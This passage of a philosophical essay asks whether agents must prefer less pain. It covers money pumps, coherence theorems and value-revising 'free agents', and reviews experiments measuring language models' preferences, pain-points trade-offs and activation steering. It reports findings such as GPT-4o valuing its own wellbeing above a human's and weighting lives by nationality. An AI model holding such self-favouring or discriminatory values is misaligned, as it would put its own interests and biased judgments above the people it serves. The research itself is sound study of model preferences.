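3. Its choice probabilities satisfy a version of Independence.
4. Those probabilities change continuously as we mix one set of options with another.

The first condition excludes some kinds of dependence on context. Evren cites a model in which an agent is undecided between two options. Adding a third option that is clearly worse than the first, but not clearly worse than the second, makes the agent more likely to choose the first. A random draw of utility functions can reproduce that effect only if the probabilities depend on which options are available.

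For a random agent, the other-things-equal claim requires almost every draw to increase in h, where "almost every" means that the exceptions have a total probability of 0.

Suppose that each time an agent chooses, it ranks the outcomes by h + c, h − c or 3h, picked at random with equal probability. It always chooses X over Z, and when two outcomes have equal clips, it always chooses the one that feels better. But it chooses Y over X a third of the time, so its choices conflict without violating the claim.

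Now suppose the agent draws −h + c with probability 0.1, and each of the other functions with probability 0.3. When two outcomes have equal clips, it chooses the worse experience 10 per cent of the time. The probability that it does so at least once in 20 independent trials is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88.

An agent like this would get through all 20 trials without choosing the worse experience about 12 per cent of the time. If the probability of drawing −h + c were only 0.01, it would do so about 82 per cent of the time. At that probability, we would need about 300 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it choose the worse experience at least once. No finite number of good choices could prove that the probability was 0.

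The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose instead that one wording in ten always makes the machine choose B. If we pick a wording at random and use it 20 times, we will see either 20 bad choices or none. The average rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance of seeing any bad choices falls from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. An experimenter who wants to find this kind of instability should therefore vary the wording.

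### Error or preference

A defender of the claim could often reasonably dismiss the machine's bad choices as errors. A surgeon who picks up the wrong syringe hasn't shown that he prefers his patient to suffer, at least if a preference is a judgment that explains what he chooses. But if the defender called every choice of the worse experience an error, no behaviour could count against the claim. We need a way to tell errors from preferences that doesn't assume the claim is true.

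One test is whether the bad choices become rarer as the difference in hedonic value grows. A machine that estimates h inaccurately will often misrank experiences with values of −4 and −4.1, but hardly ever those with values of 0 and −10. If the machine instead sometimes draws the function −h + c, it will choose the worse experience whenever it does so, however large the difference. Inaccurate estimates are therefore a poor explanation if the rate of bad choices stays at 10 per cent even when the worse experience is agony.

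A constant rate could still come from a fault that reverses one answer in ten just before the machine reports it. But such a fault should also reverse some answers unrelated to pain, such as which of two numbers is larger. A preference for the worse experience should also show up in the machine's plans. If the machine pays extra for a weaker drug, hides the stronger one and then chooses B, the choice is unlikely to be a slip.

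We might also show the machine its choice and ask whether it wants to change it. People usually correct a slip when someone points it out. But a trained agent may have learned to back down whenever a questioner sounds doubtful, so a changed answer is weaker evidence that its first choice was a slip.

The machine's preferences depend on wording, but they might still be consistent if it treats "A, described as painless" and "A, described as full sedation" as different outcomes. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. By this test, the two descriptions of A pick out one outcome, since the wording of a question makes no difference to the patient. This seems right, but the test relies on a judgment about what it is rational to care about, as does Broome's constraint on how finely to describe outcomes. A follower of Hume may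 not accept such a judgment.

The claim applies to an agent with changing preferences whenever the agent is fully informed. A machine whose utility function changes from h + c to h − c satisfies it throughout. If further training changes the function to −h, the claim implies irrationality only if the machine still knows what pain is like, and the training might have erased that knowledge.

### Money pumps

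The switching agent never chooses Z over X directly, but it can end up with Z by choosing twice. Suppose it has X and we offer it Y in exchange. It accepts if it draws h + c. We then offer it Z in exchange for Y, and it accepts if it draws h − c or 3h. It now has as many clips as it started with, and the patient has a pain of −1 that the agent could have spared her. If the agent is equally likely to draw each function, the probability that it makes both trades is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. An agent that used the same three functions as a set could also make both trades, since it has gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z.

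A defender of hedonic value might therefore hope that something forces agents to become more consistent. Gustafsson argues that rationality does, because agents who violate Completeness, Transitivity or Independence can, in some possible situation, end up paying for something they could have kept for free. His argument for Continuity falls just short of this. He treats expected-utility theory as a structural requirement, so what counts as a loss depends on what the agent cares about.

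His example is someone who takes sugar in her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The usual money pump would offer her one swap after another until she paid to get A back. If she knew about all the offers in advance, she could swap A for C and then stop. Gustafsson changes the order of the offers so that foresight doesn't save her:

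1. She has A, and can pay a penny to keep it and end the trading.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B and end the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C. If she refuses this too, she keeps A for free.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a penny. If she prefers A to B by more than a penny, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

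This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences. But Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed during the trading, so it doesn't apply directly to noise or drift. The random agent has consistent preferences whenever it chooses, and it ends up with Z because those preferences change between choices. Gustafsson also thinks it doesn't matter how unlikely a money pump is, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But training can correct a machine only for losses in situations it meets, or in others similar enough for the lesson to carry over.

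### Whether agents must maximise expected utility

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove something stronger: any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen. They infer that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. One critic replied in an online forum post that no such theorems exist. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies that violating its axioms leads to losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns strategies that are worse by the agent's own standards, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

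Money-pump arguments need assumptions that might be false, and the critic mainly disputes the argument for Completeness. That argument concerns an agent like ours, which can swap X for Y and then Y for Z. Its preferences allow either swap without requiring both. Gustafsson thinks that if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's credences and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Since neither swap seems irrational, this suggests that the gap in the agent's preferences is irrational.

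The critic answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up X, it would refuse Z and keep Y. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy never forces it to act against its preferences and protects it from every money pump for Completeness. The critic adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness.

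The dispute is about whether an agent's past choices should affect what it is rational to choose now. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and X is out of reach once the agent has swapped it for Y. This assumption is attractive as a principle of rationality. But the critic is right about artificial agents, because a machine could remember what it had refused and act on that memory to avoid ending up with Z, without ever closing the gap between X and Y.

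There may also be other stable ways for a mind to develop. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, a forum post, suggests that minds that try to maximise expected utility may get better at it for a while, and that minds that follow some other model may get better at that instead. An economy is one tentative example. It has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money. It also seems to violate Independence, since someone who spends money preparing for a flood has less influence over what happens if the flood never comes. Yet an economy can become more productive over time.

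### Consistency and direction

Even if training made an agent perfectly consistent, the agent might still prefer the worse experience, since the reversed agent also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that wavers between h and −h could become consistent by settling on either.

It may seem that an agent that usually prefers better experiences would settle on preferring them. niplav examines procedures for turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones, and finds that two of the criteria for judging such procedures are incompatible. A simple procedure is to average the agent's utility functions, weighted by how often it draws them. For the agent that draws −h + c with probability 0.1, the average is

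0.3(h + c) + 0.3(h − c) + 0.3(3h) + 0.1(−h + c) = 1.4h + 0.1c.

An agent with this utility function always chooses the better of two experiences, other things being equal. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could replace −h + c with −100h + 100c without changing any choice the agent makes when it draws that function. The average would then be −8.5h + 10c, and the agent would always choose the worse experience. The procedure therefore requires a way to compare the different functions, which the agent's choices don't provide.

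### Free agents

The forum writer who imagined the consciousness device hopes that reasoning can supply a direction. He describes a "free agent", which learns and revises its own values. It has three main parts:

- A model of the world, which it learns by perceiving and acting.
- An evaluation, which gives each state of the world a number and inclines the agent towards states with higher numbers. A designer chooses the first evaluation. In people, evolution supplies it, and we feel it as valence.
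- Reasoning, which consists of mental actions. The agent learns to use these as it learns to use its other actions.

The agent sometimes revises its evaluation by reasoning. The result depends on its previous evaluation, what it knows, and how it reasons. The writer gives the example of someone who loses his faith and stops valuing prayer.

He describes a robot that follows fixed rules to show that an agent could act on such conclusions without anything mysterious happening. Its programmers have also stored in its memory the belief that yellow is the most important colour, which at first has no effect. But another mechanism compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value. When it finds a conflict, it replaces the old rule with a more suitable one. Eventually, the robot wears yellow shoes instead of red ones on New Year's Eve. In a free agent, beliefs about value would come from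 the agent's own reasoning.

This mechanism in effect builds premise 4 into the agent, since it aligns the agent's actions with its beliefs about what is valuable. But it works equally well whether the agent believes that yellow shoes are valuable or that relief from pain is. Whether a free agent comes to care about hedonic value therefore depends on what its reasoning leads it to believe.

The writer also suggests a version with a language model. We tell the model what mathematical objective its developers trained it on, and ask what objective would produce a more moral model. We then train a new model on the objective it proposes, and repeat.

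He expects free agents to converge somewhat, but doesn't know how much or from which starting points. He thinks they might agree that reducing everyone's pain is better than maximising it, but disagree about questions that divide human cultures. He also admits that much depends on the environment. An agent that gained nothing by reasoning might never learn to reason, and one whose experiences were all neutral might never form the ideas of good and bad.

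He argues that values aren't arbitrary, citing humanity's long trend towards recognising people as moral equals and rejecting needless violence. A commenter on his post doubted this evidence because, if oppression had grown instead, people might now be celebrating their progress in loyalty to family or country. The commenter also thought the first evaluation matters far more than the writer supposes, and mentioned stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about other people. The sociopaths reportedly came to understand ordinary values better and used this knowledge to manipulate people.

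Suppose an agent's utility function is wh + c, and the agent revises the weight w by reasoning. On one rule, each revision moves w halfway to 1. An agent that starts at −1 moves to 0, then 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1. An agent that starts at 3 also approaches 1. On another rule, each revision doubles w, within limits of −1 and 1. An agent that starts at 0.1 ends at 1, while an agent that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Every agent's preferences become stable on both rules, but only the first rule leads all agents to prefer better experiences.

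Häggström's argument that a machine judges a new goal by its old one gives some reason to expect something closer to the second rule. The first would be more plausible if premise 3 were true and reasoning led agents to recognise the reason, whatever they initially valued. An experiment could distinguish the rules only if it included agents that start with a negative weight on hedonic value. Language models learn from human writing, most of which treats pain as bad, so agreement among all of them after they revised their values would fit either rule.

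## What experiments show about language models' choices

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, in any wording, without remembering its earlier answers, so unstable choices are easier to measure in a model than in a person. Some researchers have tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Others have tested what models will give up to gain pleasure or avoid pain.

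### Turning paired choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

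The models often gave mixed answers, so the researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The researchers chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers, then used them to predict the model's choices between pairs they had left out.

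In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, tended to be more predictable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

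The researchers also tested whether the models treated lotteries as expected-utility theory requires. They asked models to compare outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from those choices. They then compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. The two can differ because the utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, rather than from the odds at which it becomes indifferent, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The gap between them shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. When the model had to work out the probabilities, as with an election, the correlation was −0.68. More capable models therefore came closer to maximising expected utility, but the correlations don't establish that any model actually maximises it.

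The fitted utilities predicted answers to open questions less well. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

We can't learn anything about hedonic value from consistency alone, since the reversed agent would do equally well on all these tests. The models' actual preferences are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life weighted by health. If we treat these years as a rough measure of hedonic value, GPT-4o's choices conflict with the total claim, which gives a unit of hedonic value the same weight whoever has it,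 but not with the other-things-equal claim, because the outcomes also differ in who benefits.

The utility of N years of wellbeing also closely fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b. On such a curve, going from 10 years to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200, whereas the total claim requires the second step to add ten times as much. But this is weaker evidence against the total claim than it looks, because a model that easily distinguishes 1 year from 2 but often confuses 101 with 102 would produce a similar curve even if it valued every year equally.

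### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked their results by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options, and placing the question within long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They set the models to give their most probable answer, so hardly any of the variation came from random sampling. They sometimes reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people in different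 countries.

They also asked the models to judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did asking the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a careers coach. These changes are less trivial than reordering the answers, because a model that gives its reasons first may be considering the letters more carefully, and a careers coach might reasonably look for different things than a hiring manager would.

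The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of each pair, which removes one of the effects Khan and colleagues measured. They also compared rankings, which can stay the same even when every individual rating changes.

The studies conflict more directly on whether GPT-4o values people's lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and it ranked some countries above others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint in every comparison. They concluded that the original result may come from forcing the model to choose.

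This is a serious objection to any experiment that doesn't let a model say it is indifferent. But a model that used nationality only to break ties would still save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person, so forced choice doesn't easily explain an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. The "no preference" answers could also come from training not to sound prejudiced. Khan and colleagues point out that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, and that their experiments don't show such evaluations to be worthless.

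Mazeika and colleagues had similarly noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpreted this as expressing indifference, since treating such answers as even splits made the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly, for instance by one life.

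Models' preferences can also shift when the options stay the same. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide a sum of money between themselves and another player. Most models favoured equal splits, and seemed to dislike inequality more than people usually do in such games. Hiding the social context made them keep more. This may not be instability, because a model that doesn't know it is dealing with another person lacks a relevant fact. But the researchers got a similar shift without giving the models any new information about the game, by using control vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs.

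### Points against pain

None of these experiments was mainly about how experiences feel. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from animal research, which tests, for example, whether an animal will endure extreme temperatures to get tastier food. They told nine models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and gave its intensity either as a number up to 10 or in words ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The researchers ran each prompt 50 times.

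When choosing 3 carried no pain, all nine models chose it every time. When the prompt gave the pain's intensity as a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 if the pain was weak, but gave up points to avoid the pain once it passed a certain level. Each extra unit of pain multiplied Claude's odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level.

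On the verbal scale, Command R+ gave up points to avoid extremely intense pain, but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was excruciating. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 per cent of runs with extremely intense pain and in only 8 per cent with excruciating pain. It is hard to see why anyone who cared about the pain itself would behave like this. The models seem to have responded to the particular words as well as to the intensity they described.

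In another version, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. GPT-4o gave up a point for pleasure if it was intense enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points, although it had given up points to reduce pain. We can't say that this violates the total claim without knowing how a unit on the pain scale compares with a unit on the pleasure scale.

Choosing 3 doesn't violate the other-things-equal claim either, however bad the pain, because the options also differ in points. The model may just have been following its instructions. Choosing 2 to avoid pain is more interesting because it goes against the stated goal. Keeling and colleagues took their results to support the hypothesis that some language models have a detailed model of how strongly feelings motivate behavior. They said the experiment did not test whether language models feel anything.

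### Tracing the choice inside a model

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, played the same game with Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, a fairly small model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. These are the percentages of its valid answers:

| What the prompt added | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in numbers | 99.2% | 0% |
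| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in numbers | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

The last two rows suggest that the model responds differently to numbers and words. When numbers from 1 to 10 described the pleasure, so few answers went against the trend that the model must have chosen 2 in most runs even when the pleasure was only 1 out of 10. When the descriptions were words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating", it chose 2 only once in 400 runs. If these choices were settled preferences, the model would prefer two points with slight pleasure to three points, and three points to two points with exhilarating pleasure. By Transitivity, it would then prefer slight pleasure to exhilarating pleasure with the points equal, which violates the other-things-equal claim. A taste for weak pleasures is a poor explanation,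 though, since the model also chose 2 when the pleasure was 10 out of 10.

Bianco and Shiller then looked for the information the model used. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before producing the next word. A simple classifier could use these lists to separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting from the first layers. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's early layers may have encoded little more than which words were in the prompt. Bianco and Shiller also tested the classifiers on the same prompts they had used to fit them.

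To find out whether the model used this information, they subtracted its average activity on pain prompts from its average activity on pleasure prompts. They then added this pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and measured the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3". Without any change, this margin was 1.25, which corresponds to a 78 per cent chance of choosing 2 if we ignore all other answers. Adding the pattern at a strength of 200 raised the margin to 2.19, or 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the margin to −0.31, or 42 per cent.

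This shows that the pleasure pattern can influence the choice, but the evidence that it normally does is weak. Adding small amounts had almost no effect, and adding the pattern at one layer made the model less likely to choose "2". A comparison pattern guaranteed to favour "2" moved the margin by about 50 at the same strength. Removing the pleasure pattern from one late site lowered the margin by only 0.125. Bianco and Shiller suggest that many parts of the model contribute to the choice. They studied one model and only the first 16 of its 42 layers, and they acknowledge that adding very large amounts may push a model into states it would never enter otherwise.

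The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a similar search in a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The search was for internal states that encode how strongly the model prefers a task and that help determine which task it chooses. Finding such a state would show that a choice depends on more than the surface wording of a prompt, but it would not show whether the state felt like anything.

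### Do the preferred outcomes motivate anything?

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first fitted utilities to the paired choices of seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

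They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

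If the preferred outcomes motivated the models, the entries written for them should have won more often. They won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed entry won |
|---|---|
| Told to make its best effort | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
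| Winning would fund something harmful | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the difference. The third row compares a harmful outcome, such as research on biological weapons, with no outcome. The models wrote worse when winning would do harm, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

Readers of *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, suggested that the models may have realised the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a fairly good reply, but developers train models to avoid helping with weapons, and that training might affect the writing even if a model doesn't believe the story. The post also acknowledges that nobody had run the experiment on people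 or on models trained only to predict text.

Another reader mentioned experiments in which models' reports of their own motivation matched the tasks they chose. The reply was that a model that reports liking a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or no effect on how well they did tasks.

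The forum post *do llms have stable preferences* summarises an assessment of which tasks Opus, a model made by Anthropic, prefers. Its strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. This is also the preference that developers train for most deliberately. Opus had a weaker preference for being free to write whatever it liked, and a weak one for easier tasks.

The models may still have preferences despite these results, because a preference need not come with a feeling of wanting. Alfred Mele describes a depressed woman who has lost her motivation in general but still ranks her uncle's recovery above his illness. The models differ from her in that they responded strongly when someone told them to try harder. Their rankings seem to explain little beyond their answers to direct questions and some of their advice, so we should be cautious about using a questionnaire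 to predict what a model would do to prevent suffering.

### What the results can say about the claim

The models in the pain experiments read descriptions of pain, but nobody knows whether they have ever felt any. If they haven't, they lack the acquaintance with pain that full knowledge of it seems to require, and their choices are not evidence about how fully informed agents would choose.

The best reply is that scientists treat similar trade-offs in animals as some evidence of pain, so it would be unfair to dismiss the same evidence from machines. Keeling and colleagues answer that the inference about animals relies partly on how similar their nervous systems are to ours, and on other evidence that they feel pain. Language models, unlike animals, have also been trained on millions of descriptions of people avoiding pain. Even if models do have feelings, no pain followed when a model chose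 3, so a model that understood this could take the three points without preferring pain to its absence.

Another doubt is that the models may avoid pain because of how they were trained rather than because of anything they know about it. A defender of the claim can reply that a preference may be rational whatever its origin. Natural selection gave people their aversion to burns, and it would be odd to call the aversion irrational on that ground. The defender could add that people who had felt pain wrote much of the training text, so training passed on what they had learned, as testimony does.

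This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that training discredits a preference. But to show that knowledge produced the preference, we would have to show that training couldn't have produced the opposite preference in a model with the same knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues' work suggests that it could. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 paired choices to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, though the training included no arguments or facts about the outcomes. None of these experiments tested whether a model could be trained this way to prefer pain, which might be harder.

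Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities. The defender might take this as a sign that intelligent minds are converging on the truth, but the researchers think a likelier cause is that the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the models' agreement doesn't provide independent evidence from each model for what they agree on.

These experiments show that models can represent descriptions of pain and that such descriptions can change their choices, though the effect depends heavily on wording. They don't show that a model's preference comes from knowledge of pain. They also can't settle premises 3 and 4, which are about what an agent has reason to prefer and whether failing to prefer it is irrational. At most, experiments can test the prediction, made by defenders such as Pearce and the forum writer, that agents who learn what suffering is will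 come to prefer less of it.

### A better test

A test of this prediction should offer options that differ only in how an experience feels, and should separate the effect of information from the effect of training. We could do it like this:

1. Train small models on text from which we have removed, as far as possible, every statement that pain is bad and every description of people avoiding it. Don't reward the models for being kind or harmless.
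2. Invent two names for feelings, such as "vel" and "dro", and tell the models only that these are things people feel. Train one group of models to choose vel, train another to choose dro, and leave a third group alone.
3. Ask every model to choose between outcomes that are alike in everything except which feeling somebody has. Allow the answer "no preference". In some questions the feeling belongs to the model, and in others to a stranger.
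4. Give half of each group, chosen at random, detailed information about both feelings, including that dro is what people feel when they are badly burned and vel is what they feel in a warm bath. Don't mention that either is good or bad. Give the other half equally long information about something irrelevant, such as the history of the two words.
5. Ask the questions again in a hundred different wordings, including numbers, verbal descriptions and several languages. Include unrelated questions to detect models that have merely become more erratic.

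The invented names prevent a model from responding to "vel" and "dro" as it has learned to respond to "pleasure" and "pain". Bianco and Shiller recommend a similar precaution. Before step 4, a model's preference is like Friedman's preference between two ice creams whose ingredients she doesn't know, so we can compare the model's preferences before and after that step to see what the information adds.

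Suppose we record how often the models choose vel. The figures below are invented to show what each side might expect:

| Group | Before | After, if information decides | After, if training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to choose vel | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Not trained | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Trained to choose dro | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The bottom row is the most important. Suppose that, among models trained to choose dro, the rate of choosing vel rose to 80 per cent after they learned about the burn, but only to 12 per cent after they read the irrelevant information. We could then attribute 68 percentage points to the relevant information. If all the models given the relevant information switched to vel for themselves but not for strangers, that would be evidence against extending the prediction to other people's experience.

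A follower of Hume could say that traces of our attitude to burns had survived in the text. This would be hard to rule out, since people rarely write about burns without implying that they are bad. But we could filter out the traces more and more strictly and see whether the effect shrank. If it did, the models' training would probably explain their choices. If it didn't, the follower of Hume would need another explanation, perhaps that learning to predict human writing gives any model some human sympathies.

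If the models kept choosing dro, a defender could say that they had only read about burns and were still in Mary's position. That seems right, so the test could not refute the claim about agents who have felt pain. The result would still count against the idea that facts alone are enough, at least for models of that size. Developers usually train more capable models on far more text than anyone could clean so thoroughly, so the models we could test might also be too weak to reason well about what they had learned.

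We should also check whether any new preference affects what the models do. After they had learned about the burn, we could ask them to write one essay for a prize that would spare a stranger an hour of dro and another for a prize that would spare the stranger an hour of vel, then compare the essays. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model might choose correctly however the question is worded but write no better for the first prize.
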